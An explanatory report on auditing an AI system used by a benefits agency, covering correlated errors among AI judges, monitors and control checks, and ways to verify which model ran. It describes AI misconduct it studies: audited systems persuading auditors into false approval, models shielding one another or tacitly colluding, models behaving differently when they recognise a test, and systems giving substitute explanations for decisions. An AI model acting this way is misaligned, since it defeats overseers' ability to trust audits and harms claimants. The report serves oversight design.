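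A panel of many models can provide much less independent evidence than its size suggests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, their votes contain about as much information as those of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges. By this measure, the three leading models were equivalent to 1.4 judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the second sentence followed from the first. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. Still, a supplier that advertises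 "nine AI auditors in agreement" may be offering little more evidence than two auditors would.

Error correlations look even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation reflects surprising events rather than shared blind spots, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

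Shared errors can also lead several decision-makers to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some of the excluded applicants may have been a poor fit for the job. Similarly, if a claimant gets a second opinion from another AI system, it could repeat the first system's error. A person who reads her documents is likely to be a better safeguard.

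### Accuracy or difference

The agency may have to choose between a very accurate second auditor and one that makes different mistakes. For auditors with unequal miss rates q₁ and q₂, the probability that both miss a fault is

q₁q₂ + r × √(q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂)).

Suppose the first auditor misses 20% of 200 faults. The second auditor could be another leading model, which misses 10%, or a small open-weight model, which misses 35%. The leading model's misses have a correlation of 0.56 with the first auditor's, while the small model's have a correlation of only 0.07. Either pairing would leave about 17 faults undetected. The small model will probably raise more false alarms, but it may be cheaper, and the agency can run it on its own computers.

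This advantage depends on what the agency does with the results. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six advanced ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models alone reached 93.3%. Several weak judges can outvote a strong one that is right. The agency avoids this if caseworkers check every file that any auditor flags.

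### Why models make the same mistakes

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why AI models share errors, but have not settled on one. The leading developers all train on large parts of the public internet. Many also train on text written by other companies' models, which can pass on those models' tendencies. Developers then use similar methods to reward the answers people prefer.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 18 models from six families for shared errors. It gives most weight to easy questions, because two models that fail a very hard question together may have nothing else in common. The study found links across families, including between recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These links were more common among models with unpublished weights than between those models and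 open-weight ones. This agrees with the low correlation Hossain and colleagues found in mixed pairs, but Kuai and colleagues say their method can't identify the cause.

Training on people's preferences may be one reason models make the same errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes the shared errors to this training and calculates that ten copies of one model are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models this way, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training was brief, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer training of commercial models.

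The problem may persist as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though they compared only models from different developers. An auditor that shares few faults with the agency's model today may therefore share more after both developers release new versions.

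### Auditors that favour similar models

An auditor's own errors also affect how it marks another model's work. If it would have counted the March deposit as wages, it will not flag a recommendation that made the same mistake. It may also reject a correct recommendation because it would have got that case wrong. Kim and colleagues observed both effects in models acting as judges, which overrated weaker models, particularly those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. An agency that uses a weak auditor on a stronger model should therefore expect many false alarms.

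Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). The study did not establish that similarity caused the higher marks.

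Judges also favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this with medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Each judge favoured answers from its own model family about as much. Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias, which was about 8% smaller when the judges could see them. The mostly anonymous marking in Anthropic's half of the 2025 exercise with OpenAI therefore probably gave less protection than it seemed to.

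*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier studies and warns that a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, not because it is biased. Comparing each judge's marks with those of outside judges on the same answer reduces the risk of mistaking quality for bias, but doesn't remove it if the outside judges share an error of their own.

Style may explain part of the bias. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. The agency can limit the influence of style by giving the auditor the original documents and making it reach its own decision before it sees the audited model's reasons. Checking against documents also helps when auditors agree, because they can all miss the same false statement. *JuryProbe* (2026) examines this problem in panels of models that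 judge facts without access to sources. Its method picks out the approvals most at risk of this shared error and sends them to be checked against evidence.

### Where models really differ

Models from different companies can weigh the same values differently. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. On more than 220,000 of these requests, at least two models differed meaningfully, and on more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. One request was about whether an internet provider should charge poor rural customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairer prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

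The researchers designed these requests to provoke disagreement, so the figures don't measure how often models differ in ordinary work. Claude models also did most of the scoring. But the differences are large enough to show that models can share blind spots about facts and still weigh values differently. The agency may gain little from a competitor's model when the question is whether a deposit was back pay, and more when it is whether a claimant had a reasonable excuse for returning a form late.

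Disagreement about values doesn't show which auditor is right. Zhang and colleagues asked three models from different companies whether other models' responses had followed OpenAI's published rules. The three agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and they often disagreed because they interpreted a rule differently. If the agency's auditors split over the meaning of "reasonable", a majority vote would hide an ambiguity in the law. The agency should refer the question to its lawyers and publish the answer, so that claimants can challenge it.

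### Auditors that the audited party talks round

An auditor can find a fault and then withdraw the finding. The commentator Rohit Krishnan tested this in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a small experiment with 150 cases about procurement, access permissions and the disclosure of AI models' weaknesses. In each case, one AI system defended a decision with some evidence but not enough to meet a stated requirement, so the correct verdict was to refuse approval. The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the test, the audited system then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

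In the 25 cases without a right of reply, the auditor never wrongly approved the decision. Where the audited system could reply, Krishnan measured a 12% rate of "persuasion-induced false compliance", meaning that the auditor objected at first but then approved the decision even though the audited system had offered no new evidence. In one example, a model had performed badly for a group of small-business customers. The audited system admitted the problem but suggested disclosing it and doing more tests later, and the auditor accepted. The rate fell to 4% when Krishnan reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence.

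This is one commentator's small study, and its result could be due to chance. If the true error rate without a reply were also 12%, an auditor would still make no mistakes in 25 cases about 4% of the time. All the cases also had the same correct outcome, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a reply would have saved a decision that the auditor had wrongly criticised. The result is still plausible, because when METR used AI agents to study the Hugging Face incident, the agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

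Krishnan suggests a rule for such changes of mind. An auditor that has objected that a requirement is unmet may later approve the decision only if the audited party supplies admissible evidence that meets the requirement, or if the auditor explicitly withdraws the requirement and explains why. In the invented case, suppose the auditor objects that nothing in the file shows the March deposit was wages. Under the rule, the objection stands if the agency's model replies only that such deposits usually are wages and that the claimant can always appeal. A payslip for that amount could remove the objection. So could a written explanation that the benefit rules count back pay as income, which would make it irrelevant whether the deposit was wages.

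Krishnan doubts his own rule. It requires the agency to foresee what the auditor might need to consider, and it is often unclear what counts as new evidence. A better argument about the same documents can be a good reason to change a verdict, as it can in an appeal court. To address this, the agency could let the auditor propose a change and have a person approve it after seeing the first verdict, the reply and the final verdict side by side. The agency should keep the right of reply, because its model may point to a document that the auditor overlooked.

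### Rivals that exaggerate and rivals that keep quiet

Brin's argument that rival AI systems will restrain one another assumes that each gains from exposing the others. At present the gains go to companies, and a company that audits a competitor can profit from a damaging report even if it is false. The agency can discourage exaggeration by charging for mistaken flags. If it paid €100 for each flag that an independent checker confirmed and charged nothing for mistaken ones, the auditing company would earn most by flagging all 10,000 files. If it also charged €25 for each mistaken flag, flagging a file would pay only when the chance of a fault was above 20%, because at 20% the expected payment (0.2 × €100) equals the expected charge (0.8 × €25).

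It is harder to detect when an auditor leaves out a fault than when it exaggerates one. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), the conditions that help collusion include weak outside monitoring and a small number of parties that deal with each other repeatedly, can observe one another and can punish anyone who stops cooperating. Audits among a handful of AI developers could easily meet these conditions. Two companies that audit each other every year may learn that a harsh report brings a harsh one in return, and both may soften their reports without ever discussing it.

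Software can reach this kind of understanding too. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs learned this over many rounds, so the result doesn't show that language models would withhold findings about each other in an audit. But researchers have observed AI models shielding other models, so a committee shouldn't assume that an auditor model will report everything it finds.

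Competition authorities have long experience with human collusion, and the agency could adapt several of the practices that Idowu and colleagues describe.

| Practice among people | Reason it works | Version for the agency's audits |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | A member of a cartel can break ranks without the others seeing it in time | Each auditor files its findings with the committee before it sees anyone else's |
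| Help for new entrants | Newcomers have no part in existing understandings | At least one auditor comes from outside the large developers, such as a university team with an open-weight model |
| Leniency for the first to confess | Every member fears that another will confess first | The first company to report an understanding between auditors gets a reduced penalty |
| Staff rotation | Overseers don't get too close to those they oversee | The committee changes the auditors regularly and avoids having two companies audit each other |
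| Statistical screening | Coordinated bids leave patterns | The statistician compares how often an auditor catches the same planted faults in a competitor's model and in an unconnected one |

Leniency can be a powerful incentive to confess when the penalties are large. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price cartel to the European Commission. New entrants can matter as much. France's three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012, and all three then launched low-cost brands.

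Some of these remedies work badly if the agency applies them to models, because a developer could slightly alter a punished model and release it under a new name. Brin's permanent identities are meant to solve this problem. Penalties should therefore fall on companies. The agency also needs to distinguish collusion from useful cooperation. Auditors can all improve by sharing test methods, so the rules could allow that but forbid them to discuss findings before filing them.

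### A checklist for the benefits agency

The agency can combine these checks when it selects auditors. The committee's statistician should control the tests, because the agency and its supplier would both benefit from an auditor that finds few problems.

1. Require each candidate to declare its owners, large investors and contracts with the company that supplies the agency's model. The national audit office can check these declarations against company registers and accounts.
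2. Ask which earlier model each candidate descends from and which other models' text its developer used in training. Reject any that share a base model with the agency's system, and treat a refusal to answer as a possible shared origin.
3. Give all the candidates the same test files, including at least 100 with known faults and a larger number of sound ones. Take some of the faults from appeals that claimants won. Record each candidate's miss rate and false-alarm rate, and the correlation between every pair.
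4. Have each candidate decide the same cases that the agency's model decided, and count how many of that model's mistakes it repeats.
5. Choose the pair that leaves the fewest faults undetected while producing no more flags than caseworkers can check properly. This may not be the two candidates with the best individual scores.
6. Make each auditor decide from the original documents before it reads the model's reasons, and save that first verdict where neither the agency nor its supplier can change it.
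7. Record every reply to the auditor, apply Krishnan's rule, and have a person review each verdict that changes from an objection to an approval.
8. Collect the auditors' findings separately, and penalise false alarms as well as missed faults.
9. Repeat the tests whenever the agency's model, an auditor or the benefit rules change.
10. Track the faults that tribunals find in files that every auditor approved. If most of them involve the same mistake, look for an auditor that catches it, and have people check that kind of file until the agency finds one.

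## Proving that the audit examined the system in use

An auditor that reliably finds planted faults can still examine the wrong system. In the invented case, the company might show the auditors its best model while a cheaper one reads most claimants' files. It might show them the right model and change its standing instructions after they leave. The agency might hand over only the records that make it look careful, or attach reasons that somebody wrote later. The audit report could then be accurate about everything the auditors saw, and the committee could still learn very little from it about the year's 10,000 recommendations.

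### The bouncer problem

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare an online service that explains its decisions with a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. The bouncer won't admit this, so he tells one man that the club doesn't allow white shoes. The man is wearing white shoes and can't get in, so everything he can check fits the explanation.

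A decision system can produce such explanations automatically:

1. It decides the case with its real rule, which uses a forbidden characteristic.
2. It constructs a second rule that ignores forbidden characteristics but gives the same answer in this one case.
3. It explains the second rule to the person affected.

Le Merrer and Trédan proved that nobody can tell from a single explanation whether it gives the rule that made the decision or a substitute that ignores the forbidden characteristics. Suitable substitutes are easy to find because any yes-or-no rule either agrees with the decision in this case or doesn't, so half of all possible rules that ignore those characteristics would give the same decision. The proof holds even if the explanation has to be true of the person and consistent with the outcome.

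Suppose the agency's model responds to nationality, but the claimant's letter cites irregular deposits. Her deposits are irregular, so the letter looks right. Her tribunal could still restore her payments if it found that the deposits were back pay, but it could not learn from the letter that nationality played a role.

Comparing explanations across people can reveal more. If another claimant had equally irregular deposits and kept her payments, irregular deposits alone can't have been the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they match on every legitimate characteristic but receive different decisions. They show that any rule that depends on a forbidden characteristic must produce at least one such pair. Claimants' groups could look for pairs among their members' letters, and an expert with access to the model could create one by changing only the nationality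 in a file.

The search can be long. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 bank customers to predict who was a bad credit risk. They then swapped four sensitive characteristics between customers. Changing all four altered the prediction in 4.25% of cases, but changing sex and status alone did so in only 0.27%. At these rates, a tester would need 107 pairs or 1,704 pairs for a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance.)

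A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the explanations are honest, and a provider can block people who send too many queries. Real claimants rarely match on every legitimate characteristic, so the agency can usually point to some difference between them. Because a language model's recommendations also vary by chance, an expert who finds an incoherent pair should run both files several times before treating the pair as evidence of discrimination.

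### Identifying a model from its answers

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one the provider declares, usually because it is cheaper to run. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that 11 of the 24 model offerings they checked failed an identity test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A company with a public contract has more to lose than an anonymous reseller, so these rates don't carry over to the agency's supplier. But if the agency buys access through an intermediary, the findings are a reason to check who runs the model.

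An outsider can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the declared model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of doing this and found weaknesses in all of them. One of the hardest substitutions to detect was a compressed version of that model, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

| Test | How it can fail |
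|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | A hidden instruction makes it give another model's name |
| Train a program to recognise the model's style | The program did no better than guessing at telling a model from its compressed version |
| Compare the statistical pattern of many answers | When a provider diverted 20% of requests, the test detected it no more often than it raised false alarms |
| Compare scores on standard exams | Compressed models score almost the same, and a provider can send familiar exam questions to the genuine model |
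| Compare the probabilities given to each token | The tester needs a copy of the model, and the provider has to disclose the probabilities |

Cai and colleagues considered the comparison of probabilities the strongest of these tests but concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined provider.

Tests have since improved, though they still make many mistakes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of cases in which the provider ran the right model with a setting slightly changed. It also flagged 61% of cases in which the right model ran with a different level of reasoning effort. Those flags are false alarms if the question is which model ran, but the agency would still want to know about the change, because a model that reasons less may misread more files. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026)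 addresses mixed services, which divert only some requests, so the tester has to estimate what share.

The committee's expert could also test recorded cases using the method in *DiFR* (2025). The expert would run a trusted copy of the model over a saved file and the saved answer, and score how well each token fits what the copy would have written. One token gives too little evidence for a verdict, so the method combines the scores of many. The provider can't treat these cases differently, because it answered them before anyone chose them for testing. But the result is reliable only if the saved records are accurate and the copy matches the model the provider claims to use.

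### Records that nobody can secretly change

The agency can use a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint, to make its records hard to alter unnoticed. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved the fingerprint, and a time stamp from an outside body shows that the fingerprint existed by a certain date.

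Each evening, the invented agency could compute a fingerprint for every case record, including the input, the reasoning trace, the model version and the settings. It could then combine these with the previous day's fingerprint to produce a single fingerprint for the day, and send that to the national audit office. If someone changed a March record in June, that day's fingerprint and all the later ones would no longer match the audit office's copies. The audit office would receive only a few dozen characters a day and no personal data. The agency should add a random number to each record before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the contents of a short record and check the guess.

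This is the cheapest and most mature of the remedies, since software companies have long used the same techniques to protect their own records. It proves that a record has not changed since a certain date, but not that the record was true, because the company could write the declared model's name into every record while running another model. The agency could also leave cases out. Numbering the cases consecutively helps reveal omissions, as does comparing them with the payment system and the letters the agency sent, because staff elsewhere keep those records.

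### Running the audit in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip can issue an attestation, which is signed evidence that a stated program ran there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around enclaves for developers and auditors who don't trust each other:

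1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. Neither can see what the other sent.
3. The enclave runs the tests and issues an attestation that ties the fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions to the result. It publishes this in a public log.
4. When the model is in use, it runs in an enclave again. Each answer comes with an attestation that the audited model produced it.

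The last step is to prove that the audited system is the one in use. Without this step, the agency could pass the audit with one model and then run another.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), a difference of about 48 times. Their headline figure of 21.7 times matches a comparison with the same kind of computer without the enclave. Most of the extra cost arose because their enclave had no GPU. When Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on an Nvidia H100 GPU, using an enclave reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Cost is therefore a weak reason to avoid using an enclave for a model that fits on one such GPU. However, Schnabl and colleagues warned in 2025 that enclaves could not yet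 spread a large model over several GPUs.

Enclaves require everyone to trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack them. An attestation also covers only what the enclave measures. If the enclave doesn't measure the AI company's standing instructions, the company can tell the audited model to be stricter with claimants without changing the model's fingerprint. The agency's contract should therefore require the attestation to cover instructions and settings. Compression can also change a model's answers. The compressed Llama model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model, so an audit of one is weak evidence about the other.

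Ansari surveys 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial products, but Ansari considers them ready only if the organisation running the system cooperates. A parliamentary committee most needs these methods when the agency does not cooperate.

### Proving the computation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. To use one with a language model, the developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment. Each answer can then come with a proof that a model with this fingerprint produced this text from this prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's hardware.

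Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters (weights). Two systems released in November 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic built one of them, FlashProve, with academic and commercial partners, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg presents the other in *Sable* (2026).

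| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | 72 to 94 times as much | 41 to 50 times as much |

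The developers measured these figures themselves, and each compared their system with different software, so the last row is only a rough comparison. Sable's proofs would gradually reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models with published weights.

Both systems prove the work of a modified model that calculates only with whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary from one computer to another, which makes an exact proof of their work impossible. Solberg's modified model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, for FlashProve, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the modified model's preferred token at every position. The agency would have to use the modified model for its real cases and test how well it handles benefit files. The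 agency can't add proofs to old decisions, and a mismatch between an ordinary reply and the modified model's choices is not evidence of cheating.

Proofs also differ in what they cover. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a reply that someone has cut short still passes FlashProve's check as a shorter reply. In the invented case, the missing part could be the sentence that raised the possibility that the March deposit was back pay. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the point where it should stop. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that FlashProve also can't cover replies in which the model chooses tokens partly at random. Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype.

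A public body can now afford these proofs. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At the same hourly price, proving a 16,384-token file would cost about 28 cents. Proving all 10,000 recommendations would therefore cost about $2,800 and occupy one GPU for 46 days. The bigger obstacle is that the agency would have to choose a fairly small open-weight model.

### A proven model with unproven reasons

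Suppose Sable proves that the declared model read the claimant's file and wrote "Her deposits exceed the limit, so payments should stop." The proof would be equally valid if the model had really responded to the note calling her "uncooperative". It establishes which model wrote the sentence and from which input, but not whether the sentence gives the model's actual reason. An auditor still has to run a cue test or a similar experiment to find that out, but can now be sure of testing the right model.

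A proof or attestation prevents the agency from having a second model compose a respectable reason and presenting it as the first model's reasoning, because the proof for that text would fail. The first model can still give a respectable reason that isn't the real basis for its decision.

A proof also does not establish that the file was accurate or complete. If a clerk left out the letter about arrears, the proof would still confirm that the right model processed the file it was given. The tribunal should therefore ask for the input used to compute the fingerprint and compare it with the claimant's own documents.

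### Models that recognise a test

Even the right model, with the right settings, may behave differently during an audit because of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that someone is testing it. An invented file may have an unusually tidy story or an obvious temptation, and a model that notices may be more careful than it would be with a real claimant. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the main limits of testing a finished model shortly before release.

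Developers now report signs of evaluation awareness in their system cards. OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, described more of these signs in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. Such counts are hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. A forum given a low count should ask whether the developer counted only written remarks, which tests it included, and whether the model behaved differently when the tests looked more realistic.

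Using real cases avoids much of the problem. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models before deployment, when there are no real cases to examine. The benefits agency has thousands. If an expert reruns old files through the model, nothing in their wording is artificial, although old dates or a sudden batch of 500 files might still reveal to the model that it is being tested. Examining the original decisions is better still, since the model had no sign that anyone would select those cases.

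The committee can also compare the model's error rates on real decisions and test files. Suppose people recheck 1,000 real decisions and find 20 mistakes, while the model makes only five on 1,000 test files of similar difficulty. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. If the records and attestations show that the same model ran with the same settings both times, evaluation awareness becomes a likely explanation. Whatever the cause, the committee should rely on the error rate from real decisions.

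Old cases can't cover situations that haven't happened yet, such as a change in the benefit rules, so the agency still needs invented cases. But their results deserve caution. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that such results reveal much outside the tested settings.

### How many decisions to check

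The committee doesn't have to verify every decision. If an undeclared model handled a share p of them, and each check recognises its work with certainty, the chance of finding at least one such decision in n random checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of decisions are undeclared, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 5% are undeclared, 59 checks are enough. The size of the agency hardly matters, because the chance depends on the share of decisions that are undeclared rather than their total number.

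Real checks sometimes miss the undeclared model's work. If each check recognises it with probability d, the formula uses p × d instead of p. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection.

| Share of decisions by the undeclared model | Every check works | Checks catch 78% | Checks catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 383 | 598 |
| 5% | 59 | 76 | 119 |
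| 20% | 14 | 18 | 29 |

The 78% detection rate in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* is for a whole service, and recognising the model behind a single decision is harder.

False alarms cause more trouble than missed cases. If a check wrongly flags 8% of genuine decisions, 383 checks would produce about 30 false flags and three correct ones. The committee couldn't accuse the company on that evidence. More checks of the same kind would add both false and correct flags, so the committee would need a second method that almost never flags a genuine decision.

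Sealed records and mathematical proofs work well together. The agency would run the modified model and send its daily fingerprints to the audit office. At the end of the year, the committee would draw 299 case numbers at random and require a proof for each. At Solberg's speeds, proving 299 long files would take one GPU about 33 hours and cost about $80. Because the agency couldn't know in advance which cases the committee would choose, it would have to use the declared model for all of them or risk exposure. A missing record or proof must count as a failed check, since otherwise the agency could hide its use of another model by withholding the evidence.

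If all 299 pass, the committee can be 95% confident that the undeclared model handled less than 1% of the decisions. That could still affect almost 100 people. A national sample with no failures is also weak evidence about one small regional office, so a committee that suspects a particular office should draw a separate sample there.

### Who verifies the verifier

Each of these checks relies on something else that could be wrong. The committee relies on a program to check the proofs, and someone has to check that program. FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean. The two agreed on every test proof, according to Help Net Security. But Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so a person has to compare them.

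No technical step can end this regress, because any new checker would itself need checking. A forum can make a hidden failure less likely by relying on several parties, who would all have to fail in the same way at once for it to stay hidden. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on secure hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. However, a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test questions.

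Human evaluators need similar safeguards. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories call for AI companies to admit several evaluation organisations that the companies neither own nor govern, and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to disclose where they disagree. These disagreements are especially useful to a committee because they show where to look next, and a single agreed report might hide them.

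The chain of checks can reasonably stop at one that whoever doubts the result can repeat. A claimants' group that distrusts the audit office can download a proof and check it on an ordinary computer, using a verifier that the office didn't write. A claimant can compare the file behind the fingerprint with her own payslips. Where people can't repeat the check, as with confidential files, the chain should end with a named person who must answer to some outside body for the result. The head of the audit office, whom parliament can question and dismiss, is one example.

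Cost also limits how many checks are worth running. Another 299 clean checks would lower the committee's upper estimate of undeclared decisions from 1% to 0.5%, or from about 100 people to about 50. If the agency's declared model already makes 200 wrongful recommendations a year, the committee would probably help more claimants by paying people to reread case files.

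## Giving audit findings public force

Suppose people do reread the files, and an auditor confirms that the benefits agency's model keeps counting back pay as wages. The agency could thank the auditor, file the report and continue to stop payments. Whether anything changes depends on who commissioned the audit, who chose and paid the auditor, who may publish the findings, who must respond, and what happens if they don't.

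### Who commissions the audit

Whoever commissions an audit sets its question, and a narrow question can protect an agency even from a strict auditor. The invented agency could ask whether its model follows its written instructions and get a truthful yes, even though those instructions tell it to treat every deposit from an employer as wages. A parliamentary committee is more likely to ask how many people wrongly lost money. The committee should write the terms itself, or have the national audit office do so, after asking claimants' groups what they want to know. The agency's contract with its supplier must grant auditors access on those terms, or the committee will get only what the agency and the supplier choose to offer.

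### Who selects and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this choice in a field experiment, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the bill, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years:

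1. Each factory got a randomly assigned auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements (back-checks).
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. The factories they audited cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

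The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. But it introduced the first three changes together, so it can't show how well random assignment would work without back-checks.

The invented agency could copy most of this design. The national audit office would collect a fee from every public body that uses an AI system and pay the auditors from that pool. It would draw lots among pairs of auditors that did about equally well in the committee's tests, so that random selection doesn't pick a bad auditor. Files with planted errors would serve as back-checks.

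The design is harder to apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. An engineer can remeasure smoke with the same instrument and compare it with a legal limit, whereas evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model is deceptive. Few organisations can evaluate these models, so a lottery would have few entrants. The false reports in Gujarat seem to have come mostly from auditors who had a reason to distort their readings, but better incentives won't help an honest auditor that misses a fault.

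A developer can also influence an evaluator without paying it, because the evaluator depends on the developer for access. METR does its assessments unpaid and raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, but a developer that dislikes its report can still decline to invite it back. A law guaranteeing evaluators access would remove that threat, which central payment alone cannot do.

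### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" at his company. The companies' later agreements differ considerably from one another.

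On 18 September, Anthropic named its first partner, Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledged that no standards existed for evaluators' access or reporting. Both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

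Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025, it announced a joint business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 of its professionals on Claude. The evaluators' public letter on minimum conditions for embedding says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and Accenture appears not to meet that condition. Its findings could still be right, but a forum should want someone else to replicate them.

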